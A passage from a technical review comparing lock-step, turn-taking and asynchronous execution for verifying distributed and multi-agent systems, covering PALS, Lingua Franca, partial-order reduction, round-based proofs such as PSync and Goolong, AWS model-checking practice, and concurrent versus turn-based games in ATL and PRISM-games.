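In the first three rows, the number of states fell by a factor of 1,300 to 41,000, but the time fell only by a factor of 5 to 12. Tracking how many steps each process has taken may explain some of the difference. Only the approximately synchronous model allowed a check of whether the election always finishes, because with unlimited delays it might not.

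They also found a scenario in which a message circulates through the network forever, a possibility the standards committee had long debated. The fault does not occur when the machines run in lock-step, but setting Δ = 1 was enough to find it.

### Recovering rounds without synchronised clocks

*Quasi-synchrony* (Bourke, 2018) also discusses loosely time-triggered architectures, which run on the same kind of nearly periodic machines but reproduce the rounds of the original design exactly. In one version, a machine starts its next round only when it has received all the messages of the current round and all the recipients of its own messages have acknowledged them. This prevents machines from missing a message or using one twice.

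Acknowledgements make the rounds longer. Suppose each machine checks its inputs at least every 21 milliseconds and messages take at most 5. Once every machine has sent its messages, the recipients read them within 26 milliseconds, and the senders read the acknowledgements within another 26. A round can last 52 milliseconds, even if computing takes no time. A crashed machine also stops its neighbours, because they wait forever for its acknowledgement. Another version replaces acknowledgements with a fixed wait, so a crash doesn't stop the neighbours, but it requires reliable limits on the delays and on the machines' speeds.

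Engineers can also give up common rounds between machines. Each machine then works in lock-step internally but exchanges messages with the others at any time. This design is called a globally asynchronous, locally synchronous system, and each machine in it is a synchronous island. The flight guidance system with independent clocks was built this way, and its two sides could both end up flying because one missed a message.

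Contracts can make such systems manageable. Suppose two robots share a single token, a message that gives permission to use the bridge. Each robot's contract requires it to enter the bridge only while it holds the token, and to pass the token on only when it is off the bridge. If the network never duplicates the token, at most one robot can be on the bridge, regardless of the order of steps or how long messages take. A model checker can prove that each robot meets its contract using a lock-step model of that robot alone, and the asynchronous part of the proof only has to track the token.

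As in the flight guidance system, a contract can't guarantee a response in the next round, because the islands have no common rounds. Token passing also weakens the liveness guarantee, because both robots wait forever if the network loses the token.

### Logical time in Lingua Franca

Lingua Franca, a language from Edward Lee's group at Berkeley and its partners, allows a more flexible form of synchrony. Programmers build a system from components called reactors and write each one in an ordinary language such as C, C++ or Python. Every event carries a tag, which consists of a logical time and a counter that orders events at the same logical time. Reactors process events in tag order, and a reactor with no event at a given tag does nothing. Two robots with different tasks can therefore run at different rates, whereas in a simple lock-step system both act in every round.

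When several reactors have events with the same tag, the program's structure determines the order. If one reactor's output is another's input, the first runs before the second. Inside a reactor, the pieces of code run in the order the programmer wrote them. Reactors that don't affect each other can run in parallel without changing the result. As in Lustre, the compiler rejects instantaneous loops.

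The same inputs with the same tags therefore always produce the same outputs, except where the programmer's own code behaves unpredictably. Sensor readings receive their tags from the local clock when they arrive, so two real-world trials can still differ, but an engineer who records the tags can replay a failure.

When a program runs on several machines, each machine must determine when it can safely process an event, because a message with an earlier tag might still be on its way. In Lingua Franca, either a central coordinator can control how far each machine advances, or each machine can wait for a fixed time based on the expected delays and clock skew. This wait serves the same purpose as the margins in the PALS formula, but its length can differ between machines. If a message still arrives too late, the program can detect this from the message's tag and respond.

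The fixed order of events also simplifies verification. Lin, Manerkar and colleagues presented the LF Verifier in *Towards Building Verifiable CPS using Lingua Franca* (2023). A programmer writes a safety property next to the code, for example that a train's doors never open while it is moving. The tool translates the program into a formal model, calculates how many steps it needs to examine, and searches those steps for a violation. It gave the correct answer automatically for 21 of 22 test programs.

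The programs were small, and the tool supports only a limited part of C. Its analysis also uses logical time, so engineers still have to show that the physical machines keep up.

### Waiting for the slowest component

In lock-step, every round lasts until the slowest component has finished. This costs little if computing times are similar, but it can cost a great deal if they vary. Suppose 100 components each need 10 seconds on average, and their times are independent and exponentially distributed, so that most are short and a few are very long. With 100 components at work, the first finishes after an average of 10/100 seconds. The next takes another 10/99 seconds, and so on until the last one, which takes another 10. The expected length of a round is

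10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 52 seconds

On average, a component therefore works for 10 seconds and waits for 42. If the components ran independently, each would complete about five steps in the time of one round, although some steps might use outdated information. With 1,000 components, a round lasts about 75 seconds on average.

The long waits come from rare, very slow computations. If the times were spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds, the average would still be 10, but a round with 100 components would last just under 20 seconds. Limiting the longest computation times can therefore shorten rounds more than reducing the average.

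PALS needs such a limit in any case, because its rounds have a fixed length. An exponential distribution has no maximum, so no period is always long enough. For all 100 components to finish in 99 per cent of rounds, the period would have to allow 92 seconds for computing.

Designers can reduce the overhead by synchronising only the decisions that need it. In the aircraft that Sha and colleagues describe, a supervisory controller sets the engines' power in synchronised rounds, while each engine's controller adjusts it much more often and without waiting for the others. If the supervisor orders 10 per cent more power from both engines and the left one develops a fault, the right engine still follows the order, and the supervisor corrects the imbalance in a later round. Designers can also let slow components act only every tenth round, but then the others have to work with older results.

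### Consistency, availability and latency

Some waiting is unavoidable if machines have to agree on the latest information. A well-known result about databases, the CAP theorem, says that when a network fault separates two machines, they can't both keep answering requests and always give up-to-date answers. Lee and colleagues extended this to ordinary delays, and call the result the CAL theorem, for consistency, availability and latency. For two machines, its main message is

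unavailability ≥ latency − inconsistency

Unavailability is how long a machine takes to respond, and inconsistency is how outdated its information about another machine may be. Latency includes network delay, computing time and clock error. Suppose the latency is 30 milliseconds. A robot that needs up-to-date information about another robot has to wait 30 milliseconds before it responds. If the information can be 20 milliseconds old, the robot only has to wait 10 milliseconds. If it can be 30 milliseconds old, the robot can respond at once. When the connection breaks, latency has no limit, so the robot has to either act on outdated information or wait indefinitely.

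The right choice depends on the task. A robot should wait before it enters the bridge, because outdated information could cause a collision. But if a person steps in front of it, it should brake at once and inform the others later. In Lingua Franca, programmers can make this choice separately for each connection. They use a logical delay on a connection to specify how old the information may be, and a deadline to specify how quickly a reactor must respond.

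### What happens when a machine misses its deadline

Suppose a computation in the 17-millisecond PALS example takes 12 milliseconds, exceeding its limit of 10. If the message then crosses the network in 1 millisecond, it still arrives in time. But if the message takes 5 milliseconds and the sender's clock is as slow as possible, the message arrives 18 milliseconds after the round's nominal start, which is 2 milliseconds after the fastest receiver started its next round. A system can therefore run for months with a wrong limit and then fail when several delays coincide.

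The bisimulation no longer holds from that round on, because the receiver computes its next state without a message it would have in the synchronous design. If it uses the previous message instead, it acts on a reading that is one round too old, which was enough to put both robots on the bridge at once. The late message can also replace or delay the next one, so the error may affect several rounds.

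Plain PALS messages carry no round number, so a receiver cannot distinguish a late message from one that arrived on time. If each message includes its round number, the receiver can discard those that are too old.

Designers can then include missing messages in the synchronous model. The formal model that Steiner and Rushby use already distinguishes the messages sent in a round from those that arrive. At the bridge, each robot could treat a missing message as a report that the other robot is on the bridge. It would then enter only after receiving a current message that allows it to, so the safety proof would still hold whichever messages are missing. The robots may have to wait longer, and they would wait forever if messages stopped arriving altogether.

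This solution works at a bridge because waiting there is safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its design needs another response, such as handing control to a backup computer. Both computers then have to agree on when the handover happens, even though a missing message may have caused it. The synchronous model must include the handover and the number of late messages the system can tolerate.

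## Can asynchronous software be proved correct as if it ran in rounds?

PALS makes the machines keep to common rounds. Another approach leaves them asynchronous and uses rounds only in the proof. This works because many orders of steps lead to the same result, so a proof about one order can cover the others.

### Steps whose order does not matter

Godefroid and colleagues call two steps independent if neither can make the other possible or impossible, and taking them in either order leads to the same state. Two robots that read the same sensor take independent steps. If one robot writes a value that the other reads, the order can matter.

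At the bridge, "A looks" and "B looks" are independent because looking changes nothing. "A enters" and "B enters" are also independent once both robots have decided to go, because both end up on the bridge in either order. But "A enters" and "B looks" are dependent, since B sees something different if A has already entered. We can turn any of the four colliding orders into any other by swapping neighbouring independent steps. Three orders therefore represent all six, one in which A goes first, one in which B goes first, and one in which both look before either enters. A model checker that examines only these three still finds the collision.

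Partial-order reduction automates this. In each state, the model checker looks for a component whose next step is independent of everything the others could do before it, and explores only that step. For the five components that never interact, it can follow a single order through 21 states, the same number as under turn-taking, instead of exploring all 3,125. But if the property is that A and B are never both halfway through their tasks, a checker that always finishes A's task first would miss a violation. The checker also must not postpone one component forever because another keeps running in a loop.

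Godefroid and colleagues used a milder version that still visits every state but reaches it by fewer routes. In their model of a mutual exclusion protocol, which has 100,195 states, this reduced the number of steps explored from 354,378 to 103,931, but the search took 81 seconds instead of 35. The method saved memory, because a search that rarely returns to a state can discard it without repeating much work. They explored one model with about 250,000 states while storing only about 500 at a time, though this took about three times as long as usual.

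Pelánek (2005), in *On-the-fly State Space Reductions*, applied the stronger version to well-known case studies and measured how many states remained. In the 14 models where it had any effect, between 4.2 and 99.9 per cent remained, with a median of 46 per cent. The reduction suited loosely coupled components, but he could not apply it to many models that relied on shared variables or frequent rendezvous. Pelánek concludes that no single reduction shrinks realistic models to much below 5 per cent of their original size. He attributes claims of "drastic" savings to toy models that researchers enlarge by raising a parameter.

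These results cast doubt on the earlier estimate that partial-order reduction could shrink the asynchronous active-standby model to about 1 per cent of its states. If 5 per cent remained, the model would still have about 150,000 states, over 800 times as many as the synchronous one. But messages in the asynchronous model can arrive in any order without affecting the result, so it may suit the method better than Pelánek's examples. SPIN, the tool he used, also skips some possible reduction to save time.

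### Treating a message as an assignment

Richard Lipton's reduction method, from 1975, uses independence to simplify the program before the proof begins. Suppose robot A sends its position to robot B and then writes to its own log, while B finishes a calculation and then receives the message. One possible order is:

A sends, B calculates, A logs, B receives

B's calculation doesn't use the message, so we can move it before the sending. A's logging and B's receiving concern different machines, so we can swap them too:

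B calculates, A sends, B receives, A logs

The sending and receiving are now next to each other, and we can replace them with a single assignment that copies A's position into B's memory. If we can do this for every message, we can write the proof without considering messages in transit.

If robots A and C both send messages to robot B, the order of arrival may affect what B does, so the proof has to cover both orders. But if A and C run the same code and the property being proved treats them alike, the proof only has to cover one order, because the other is the same with A and C swapped.

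### Communication-closed rounds

With some protocols, we can rearrange a whole run into lock-step rounds. Tzilla Elrad and Nissim Francez described the necessary structure in 1982. A round is communication-closed if machines use its messages only in that round. Each message carries its round number, and a machine discards messages from rounds it has already finished.

In every round, each machine first sends its messages, then waits a while, and then updates its state from the messages it has received for that round. An asynchronous run is one long sequence of these sends and updates, and we can sort it as follows:

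1. Suppose a step from a later round comes directly before a step from an earlier round. The steps belong to different machines, because each machine goes through its rounds in order. Neither step uses a message from the other, so we can swap them.
2. Suppose one machine updates directly before another sends its messages for the same round. The first machine has updated without the second one's message, so we can swap these steps too and count the message as lost.
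3. Each swap leaves one pair fewer in the wrong order. If we keep swapping, all the sends of round 1 come first, then all the updates of round 1, then the sends of round 2, and so on.

The result is a lock-step run in which some messages are lost. Every machine goes through the same sequence of states as in the original run.

The machines therefore don't need synchronised clocks, and one robot can be in round 12 while another is still in round 9. A late message would break the guarantee of PALS, but this model allows for lost messages and counts a late one as lost. It represents a crashed machine as one whose messages are all lost from some point on.

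The proof has to cover every pattern of lost messages. Even with only five machines that all send to each other, there are over a million possible patterns per round, but an inductive proof can cover them all with one formula.

### Which properties survive

Suppose robot 1 may use the bridge only in odd rounds and robot 2 only in even rounds. In lock-step, they are never on the bridge together, and they don't need to exchange messages. On asynchronous machines, robot 1 can still be in round 7 when robot 2 starts round 8, so they can collide. The rearranged run is safe because round 7 ends before round 8 starts, but the physical robots were on the bridge at the same time.

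Drăgoi, Henzinger and Zufferey prove in *PSYNC* (2016) that a property carries over from the lock-step run to the asynchronous one if, for any two runs in which every machine goes through the same states in the same order, it holds in both or in neither. Consensus meets this condition. If no two machines ever decide on different values in the lock-step run, they don't in the asynchronous run either, because each machine makes the same decision in both. The guarantee that every working machine eventually decides also carries over, provided the network delivers enough messages. Properties about the order of events on different machines, or about how long events take, don't carry over.

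People who use the system can also notice the difference if they communicate outside it. Suppose one operator sees that her robot has decided and phones a colleague, whose robot hasn't. They now know which robot decided first, but in the rearranged run both robots may decide in the same round. The theorem about users therefore assumes that they don't coordinate directly.

A protocol can use messages to restore an order between machines. The bridge rule that allows for missing messages is safe even without common rounds. A robot enters only after receiving a message that the other sent while off the bridge, and the other can't enter until it receives a similar message in return. This argument follows the chain of messages, so it has to supplement the proof about rounds.

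### What the round-based proofs cost

Drăgoi and colleagues built these ideas into PSync, a language in which programmers write a protocol as a series of rounds. PSync then runs it on an asynchronous network, using time-outs to decide when a machine moves on. One of their examples is LastVoting, a version of Paxos, a widely used consensus protocol. It repeats four rounds, each time with a different machine as coordinator:

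1. Every machine sends the coordinator its current value and the time it adopted that value. If the coordinator hears from more than half the machines, it chooses the most recently adopted value.
2. The coordinator sends this value to all the machines, and those that receive it adopt it.
3. They confirm this to the coordinator.
4. If more than half have confirmed, the coordinator announces the decision.

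Any two majorities have at least one machine in common, so a later coordinator always learns of a value that a majority has adopted. The central part of the invariant is that if any machine has decided, a majority of the machines hold the value it decided on. It includes no condition on messages because none are in transit between rounds.

PSync verified LastVoting in 16 seconds, using eight invariants that the researchers supplied. A simpler protocol, One Third Rule, took 5 seconds and needed four invariants. The invariants use the number of machines as a variable, so the proofs hold for any number of machines. However, the researchers verified only these two of the ten algorithms they implemented. Some of the others require reasoning about sets of data values, which their tool didn't support.

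Gleissenthall, Kici and colleagues compared round-based proofs with asynchronous ones in *Pretend Synchrony* (2019). Their tool, Goolong, takes an asynchronous Go program and uses Lipton's method to replace matching sends and receives with assignments. They also proved the asynchronous versions correct directly, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

One of the protocols was two-phase commit, in which a coordinator asks several databases to store a value and commits only if all of them agree. In the asynchronous proof, the invariant has to distinguish whether the request to each database is unsent, in transit, received but unanswered, or answered. After Goolong's rewriting, the corresponding invariant is only that every database contacted so far has received the proposed value.

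| Protocol | Lines of invariants, Goolong | Lines of invariants, Dafny | Time, Goolong | Time, Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | 3 | 30 | 0.2 s | 13 s |
| Raft leader election | 6 | 50 | 0.4 s | 5 min 2 s |
| Paxos, one decision | 14 | 72 | 1.8 s | 19 min 1 s |
| Total | 23 | 152 | 2.3 s | 24 min 16 s |

The reduction in invariants is more than sixfold. Including the other annotations that both proofs needed, the totals are 65 and 230 lines, a factor of about 3.5. Gleissenthall and colleagues attribute most of the speed-up to removing message buffers, which slow down the solver.

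This comparison is fairer than the one for the active-standby system because both sets of proofs concern the same asynchronous protocols. But Goolong's developers wrote both sets, and a Dafny expert might have found shorter or faster proofs. The developers may also have made the Dafny proofs easier than usual, since they used the synchronous invariants to find the asynchronous ones.

Goolong accepts a narrower range of programs than PSync. Under its method for repeated rounds, a machine can't carry information from one round to the next. This rules out a common optimisation of Paxos and would also rule out most robot controllers, whose next move depends on the result of the last one. The tool can't prove liveness properties and doesn't support machines arranged in a ring.

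*Inductive sequentialization of asynchronous programs* (Kragl, Enea and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that replaces an asynchronous program with a sequential one in the proof. Suppose a program starts n tasks that each add one of the numbers 1 to n to a total, in any order. An ordinary invariant has to describe the total for every set of finished tasks. With this method, it's enough to consider the tasks in numerical order, where after j tasks the total is j(j + 1)/2 and the others are still waiting. The user also has to show that the next task in this order can always move ahead of the other waiting tasks.

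The same idea works for Paxos, where messages from different attempts to reach a decision can overlap. In the proof, each attempt finishes before the next begins. Kragl and colleagues added the rule to an existing verifier, CIVL, and applied it to Paxos, two-phase commit and leader election protocols.

### Does an existing program fit?

PSync requires programmers to write in rounds from the start. *Communication-closed asynchronous protocols*, by Damian, Drăgoi and colleagues, instead reduces an asynchronous protocol to a synchronous one. The paper does this for several consensus protocols and for protocols that keep copies of a service consistent.

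A model checker can also test whether a program's runs fit into small phases. *On the Completeness of Verifying Message Passing Programs under Bounded Asynchrony* (2018) calls a program k-synchronizable if we can rearrange every run into phases that each exchange at most k messages. Checking this took 10 to 25 minutes for five programs with three to five processes, including an elevator controller and a device driver. k was between 1 and 4, so none needed large phases. But the times are long for such small programs, and the check only establishes that the simpler model, in which programs run in these phases, is adequate.

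More recent work builds the equivalence into a programming language. *Timetide* (2025) proves that a program distributed over several machines behaves like the same program on one machine. Engineers can therefore verify the single-machine version with synchronous observers. The paper's examples include a trading system and a simple cruise controller.

*Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony* (2026) starts from a description of the messages that all the components should exchange, and examines whether some set of components can follow it exactly without deadlocking. The components communicate by rendezvous, so there are no queues.

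### Checking asynchronous systems directly

Many engineers verify asynchronous systems without converting them into rounds. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has used Leslie Lamport's specification language TLA+ since 2011. According to the 2023 talk *TLA+ at AWS*, Amazon's engineers have created more than 100 TLA+ models.

TLA+ resembles mathematics more than programming, and many engineers found it hard to learn. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) explains that AWS therefore also adopted P, a language that describes a design as state machines exchanging messages. AWS used P when it changed its storage service S3 so that a read always returns the latest completed write. Model checking found several design errors before engineers built the new version. Models in P and TLA+ also helped engineers shorten a database commit from two network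 round trips to one and a half without making it less safe.

These successes don't all amount to proofs:

| Method | What a result without errors establishes |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive model checking of a TLA+ design | No violation for the numbers of machines and requests in the model |
| Exploring selected runs of a P design | No violation in the runs explored |
| Deterministic simulation of the actual code | No failure in the orders of events that engineers tried |
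| Comparing logs with a P specification | The recorded runs follow the specification |
| Mathematical proof | The property holds for every case the theorem covers |

P had no exhaustive model checker in 2018, so the study of k-synchronizability had to translate its P examples into another language. Brooker and Desai don't say how many machines or orders of events the S3 models covered. They use the word "proof" only for other work, such as that on Cedar, a language for access permissions, and on the boundary between a virtual machine and its host.

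Checking small cases may still find most errors. Pelánek observes that a model is very rarely correct for small parameters and wrong for large ones. This is only his experience, but it helps to explain why AWS finds bounded checks worthwhile. Bounded checks also work for programs that don't fit into rounds. In simulation, engineers run the actual code of the whole distributed system on a single thread and choose the order of events. They use this turn-taking execution only for testing, and it lets them replay a failure exactly.

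Full proofs of asynchronous systems are possible too. Gleissenthall and colleagues mention Verdi, which researchers used to prove an implementation of Raft correct, and IronFleet, whose proofs include liveness. With both, researchers reason about the asynchronous system directly, which makes the invariants much more complicated.

Some failures of large systems are difficult to describe as violations of safety or liveness. Brooker and Desai give the example of an overloaded service whose clients repeat every request that times out. The repeated requests keep the service overloaded even after the original demand has fallen. AWS uses simulation to study such behaviour. A round-based protocol can have a similar problem if its time-outs are too short for a busy network. The machines keep discarding messages that arrive late and may never reach a decision, which would make the service useless even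 though the proof of agreement remains valid.

### When the machines themselves must keep to rounds

If a property concerns only the states each machine goes through, such as agreement on a route or identical copies of a database, the proof can assume synchrony while the machines run asynchronously. This can save a lot of time, because the machines don't have to wait for the slowest one. In the earlier example of 100 components with exponentially distributed computing times, a lock-step round took 52 seconds on average. A coordinator that needs only 51 answers, as in LastVoting, has them after about 7 seconds. The slower components' answers count as lost, so this works only if the protocol can do without them.

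The machines need synchrony at run time if a property concerns their states at the same physical moment or sets a deadline. A proof doesn't guarantee that two drones stay five metres apart if one drone's round 8 could coincide with the other's round 12. A robot that must brake within 100 milliseconds needs limits on computing time and message delay, which the rearrangement doesn't take into account. Synchrony at run time also makes failures reproducible, which synchrony in the proof alone doesn't do.

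A chain of messages can replace common rounds when the order matters but the exact timing doesn't, as at the bridge. Designers can also combine the methods. A drone team could choose its route with an asynchronous consensus protocol, then use synchronised clocks to fly that route in formation.

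## Does taking turns make strategic agents easier to analyse?

In the systems discussed so far, every component follows a rule that the designers wrote. A rival company's robot or an attacker pursues its own goals, and the designers can't list its rules in advance. So the designers have to prove what their own robots can enforce, whatever the others do.

### Turn-based and concurrent games

Computer scientists model this situation as a game on a graph whose nodes are global states and whose edges are moves. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses the next state. In a concurrent game, all players choose at the same time, and the combination of their choices, called a joint action, determines the next state. Turn-based games correspond to turn-taking execution and concurrent games to lock-step. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman,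 2002) also covers asynchronous execution by adding a scheduler, an extra player that chooses which component moves next and may not pass over any component forever.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds one operator to temporal logic. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the other players do. A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next move based on what has happened so far.

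Older logics can't express that an agent can achieve something whatever the other agents do. Engineers who model-checked the shared memory of a multiprocessor wanted to show that no processor is ever permanently blocked from a memory cell, but their formula established only that a processor can eventually read the cell if all the other processors cooperate. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◊read means that processor a can eventually read the cell whatever the others do.

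### Two bridges and a rival

Suppose a courier robot has to cross a river by a north or south bridge, and a rival robot can block one of the bridges. The courier crosses only if the two robots choose different bridges. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match.

When the courier and the rival take turns, whichever chooses second sees the other's choice and always wins. Turn-based games in which everyone sees everything are determined, which means that if one side can't enforce its goal, the other can stop it from reaching that goal.

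When both choose at once, neither can be certain of winning. Whichever bridge the courier's strategy picks, the rival might pick the same one, and the rival can't be sure of matching the courier's choice. Tossing a coin would give the courier an even chance whatever the rival does, but strategies in ATL don't include coin tosses. If the courier may try again after each failure, tossing a coin gets it across eventually with probability 1, yet ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩◊crossed remains false because the rival could guess right every time.

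What players know when they choose can matter even if it makes no difference to the possible runs. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable x in each round and its environment sets y. In one version, the environment chooses y without knowing the new x. In the other, its choice can depend on the new x. Both versions have the same runs, so they satisfy the same ordinary temporal properties. But only the second version lets the environment ensure that x and y are always equal.

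### Working backwards from the goal

A turn-based game is easy to solve if the goal is to reach a certain state. Alur and colleagues give the example of a train and a gate controller.

| State | Whose turn | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Train | Outside, Requested |
| Requested | Controller | Granted, Requested, Outside |
| Granted | Train | In gate, Outside |
| In gate | Controller | In gate, Outside |

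To check whether the controller can always bring the system back to "Outside", we start with a set containing only that state and repeatedly add others. We add a state where the controller moves if at least one move leads into the set, and a state where the train moves only if all its moves do.

1. From "Requested", the controller can refuse, and from "In gate", it can send the train out. Both states join the set. "Granted" doesn't qualify yet, because the train could enter the gate.
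2. Both moves from "Granted" now lead into the set, so it joins too.

All four states are in the set, so the controller can always succeed, in at most two moves.

Now suppose the train's goal is to enter the gate. We start with "In gate" and add "Granted", where the train can choose to enter. We can't add "Requested", because the controller can refuse, or "Outside", because it leads only to itself and "Requested". A train outside therefore can't force its way in. Since the game is determined, the controller can keep it out forever by refusing every request.

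The same method works for concurrent games, except that a state joins the set if the team has a combination of moves that leads into the set whatever the other players do. Alur and colleagues prove that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula, whether the players take turns or move simultaneously.

This test treats the team as if it moved first and its opponents saw its choice. A guarantee must cover every possible reply anyway, so letting the opponents see the choice does not change which guarantees hold. Engineers with a turn-based tool can therefore let their own robots move first, and any guarantee they prove also holds when everyone moves at once. Letting the robots move second is unsafe because a guarantee may then depend on seeing the opponents' choice. For example, a courier that chooses after its rival always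 crosses the river, but this does not show that it can cross when both choose at once.

### A small matrix at every state

If certainty is impossible, engineers can calculate the highest probability of success that a player can guarantee. Suppose that if both robots choose the north bridge, the courier turns back. Its battery then runs out with probability 1/2, and otherwise it tries again. If both choose the south bridge, the rival captures the courier. Let v be the probability of crossing that the courier can guarantee at the start of an attempt. Its chances depend on the joint action:

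| | Rival chooses north | Rival chooses south |
|---|---|---|
| Courier chooses north | v/2 | 1 |
| Courier chooses south | 1 | 0 |

If the courier chooses north with probability p, it crosses with probability p·v/2 + (1 − p) against a rival that chooses north, and with probability p against one that chooses south. The rival will pick whichever is lower, so the courier does best by making them equal. This gives p = 1/(2 − v/2), and the courier's chance of crossing is also p, so

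v = 1/(2 − v/2)

A program can solve this equation by starting with v = 0 and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side. The values are 0.5, 0.571, 0.583, 0.585 and so on, approaching 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The nth value is the courier's best guarantee within n attempts.

When players take turns, the program doesn't need a matrix, because it only has to take the best value for whichever player is moving. The courier's chance is 0 if it chooses first and 1 if it chooses second.

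*PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes a model checker that uses this method for large concurrent games. In each pass, it solves a matrix game at every state using linear programming, a technique for optimisation under linear constraints.

It can be hard to know when to stop iterating. Suppose the courier's battery never runs out, so that v = 1/(2 − v). The successive values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1. A program that stops when two successive values differ by less than a millionth stops at about 0.999, so its error is about a thousand times its threshold. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that stopping rules of this kind can make results inaccurate.

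The courier also has no perfect strategy in this version. It risks capture if there is any chance that it will choose south, but the rival can block it forever if it never does. By choosing south with a probability of 1 per cent in each attempt, it can guarantee a 99 per cent chance of success, and it can raise that guarantee as close to 100 per cent as it likes.

### What joint actions cost

In complexity theory, turn-based games with chance look easier than concurrent games, where players move simultaneously. Deciding whether a player can reach its goal with at least a given probability is in both NP and co-NP for turn-based games, so a yes or no answer always has a short proof that can be checked quickly. A player's best strategy can serve as the proof because it needs only one fixed move per state. But nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem. In concurrent games,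 players may need random strategies, and the exact probabilities can be irrational, like 2 − √2. Known algorithms solve the concurrent problem in PSPACE, which contains both NP and co-NP.

In practice, the number of joint actions often matters more. Alur and colleagues measure a game's size by its number of transitions, and each state of a concurrent game has one transition for every joint action. With ten robots and three moves each, that is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 transitions per state, compared with three in a turn-based game. If five robots play against the other five, each side has 3⁵ = 243 combinations of moves, so the matrix at every state is 243 by 243.

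Rewriting the game with turns doesn't remove these combinations. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) turns a concurrent game into a two-player game by adding intermediate states that record the team's choice before the opponents reply. In the example, each original state gains 243 intermediate states with 243 replies each, so there are still 59,049 ways to complete a round. A game in which players actually take turns needs far fewer extra states. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) models a runner who moves through a network while a demon damages it. The turn-based version only doubles the number of states, to record whose turn it is.

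Turn-based games are also easier to analyse symbolically. Alur and colleagues show that standard operations on decision diagrams can compute a step of a turn-based game. For concurrent games with a compact description, computing a single step can require PSPACE or even nondeterministic exponential time, even with only two players.

If the scheduler in an asynchronous game must be fair, the upper limit on analysis time that Alur and colleagues prove grows by a factor of n·k², where n is the number of states and k the number of players. For a million states and ten players, that factor is 100 million, though this is a worst case and real games may need far less time.

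### Run times in PRISM-games

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested PRISM-games on a computer with a 2.1 GHz processor and 8 gigabytes of memory for the program. Four of their five case studies were concurrent. They used some checks to find what a team can guarantee against everyone else, and others to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by deviating alone.

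| Model | Moves | Players | States | Transitions | Question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots on a grid | Concurrent | 2 | 159,202 | 10,765,010 | Guarantee | 115 s |
| Two robots on a grid | Concurrent | 2 | 159,202 | 10,765,010 | Equilibrium | 1,080 s |
| Investors | Concurrent | 3 | 1,398,441 | 7,374,616 | Guarantee | 1,030 s |
| Investors | Concurrent | 3 | 478,761 | 2,265,560 | Equilibrium | 13,110 s |
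| User-centric network | Concurrent | 7 | 2,993,308 | 11,392,196 | Guarantee | 1,061 s |
| Aloha radio protocol | Concurrent | 3 | 556,168 | 2,401,113 | Guarantee | 318 s |
| Aloha radio protocol | Concurrent | 3 | 3,334,681 | 17,834,254 | Equilibrium | 3,129 s |
| Task scheduling | Turn-based | 2 | 659,948 | 1,798,198 | Guarantee | 90 s |

The program processed about 7,400 states per second for the turn-based model, and 1,400 to 2,800 per second for the concurrent ones when the question was about guarantees. This suggests that turn-based models are three to five times faster to analyse, but the systems and properties differed, and the study gives no times for one system modelled both ways. Kwiatkowska and colleagues confirm that concurrent games take considerably longer to analyse, because the program spends most of its time on the matrix games.

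The number of players made little difference because the tool groups them into two teams. It would probably matter more if every member of a large team had several moves in every state, because the matrix would then need a row for each combination of their moves.

Equilibria were harder to find than guarantees. For the investors, the search took almost 13 times as long on a model with about a third as many states. The extra work can be worthwhile when the players' goals don't conflict. For example, the two robots cross the grid in opposite directions and both fail if they collide. Their average chance of success was higher in an equilibrium than when one robot had to achieve the goal alone.

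A later overview, *Probabilistic model checking for strategic equilibria-based decision making*, adds correlated equilibria to the framework. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring it. A traffic light at a bridge can work this way, because a driver who sees green knows that the other side has red, and a driver who sees red would risk a collision by going.

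### What an imposed order changes

The investors' model also shows a drawback of taking turns. Two investors decide each month whether to invest or cash in, and the market can bar investments. In the turn-based version, the market sees what the investors have chosen before it responds, so their best combined profit is artificially low compared with the concurrent version. The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, but it underestimates what the investors can achieve.

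Players in a simultaneous game can move one at a time without changing the game, as long as later players can't see earlier moves. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Agent Environment Cycle Games*, compare this to a card game in which everyone reveals a card at once. The players can instead put their cards face down one after another, then turn them over together. In their proof, N agents add their actions to a queue one at a time, and one further step carries out all of them. After these N + 1 steps, the probabilities of all states, observations and rewards are the same as after one round of the original game.

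The proof requires that what each agent sees doesn't depend on the queue. In the courier's game, a rival that could see the queue would reduce the chance of crossing from 0.586 to 0. The queue also becomes part of the state, so with ten robots and three moves each, the construction multiplies the number of states by 59,049.

This matters for software that trains agents, because programs described as moving all agents at once usually update them one at a time. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who both try to step onto the same square. If the program always updates Alice first, she gets the square, and Bob has acted on an observation that was already out of date. An agent trained in this environment adapts to the program's arbitrary update order.

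In PettingZoo, a library of environments for multi-agent learning, agents act one at a time. Terry and colleagues recommend giving each agent a new observation after the previous agent has moved. This prevents Bob's problem but changes the game, because Bob now knows what Alice did. If Alice were the courier and Bob the rival, Bob would always win. An environment meant to represent simultaneous choices therefore has to queue each agent's action without showing it to the others, and settle conflicts with an explicit rule, such as a coin toss.

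Even the order of two lines of code can affect agents' rewards. In a popular environment called *pursuit*, eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random. The program moved the evaders after the pursuers but before it checked for captures, so a surrounded evader could slip away and the pursuers' reward depended partly on luck. Swapping the two lines improved the expected reward of the learned behaviour by up to 22 per cent.

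### Teams that cannot see everything

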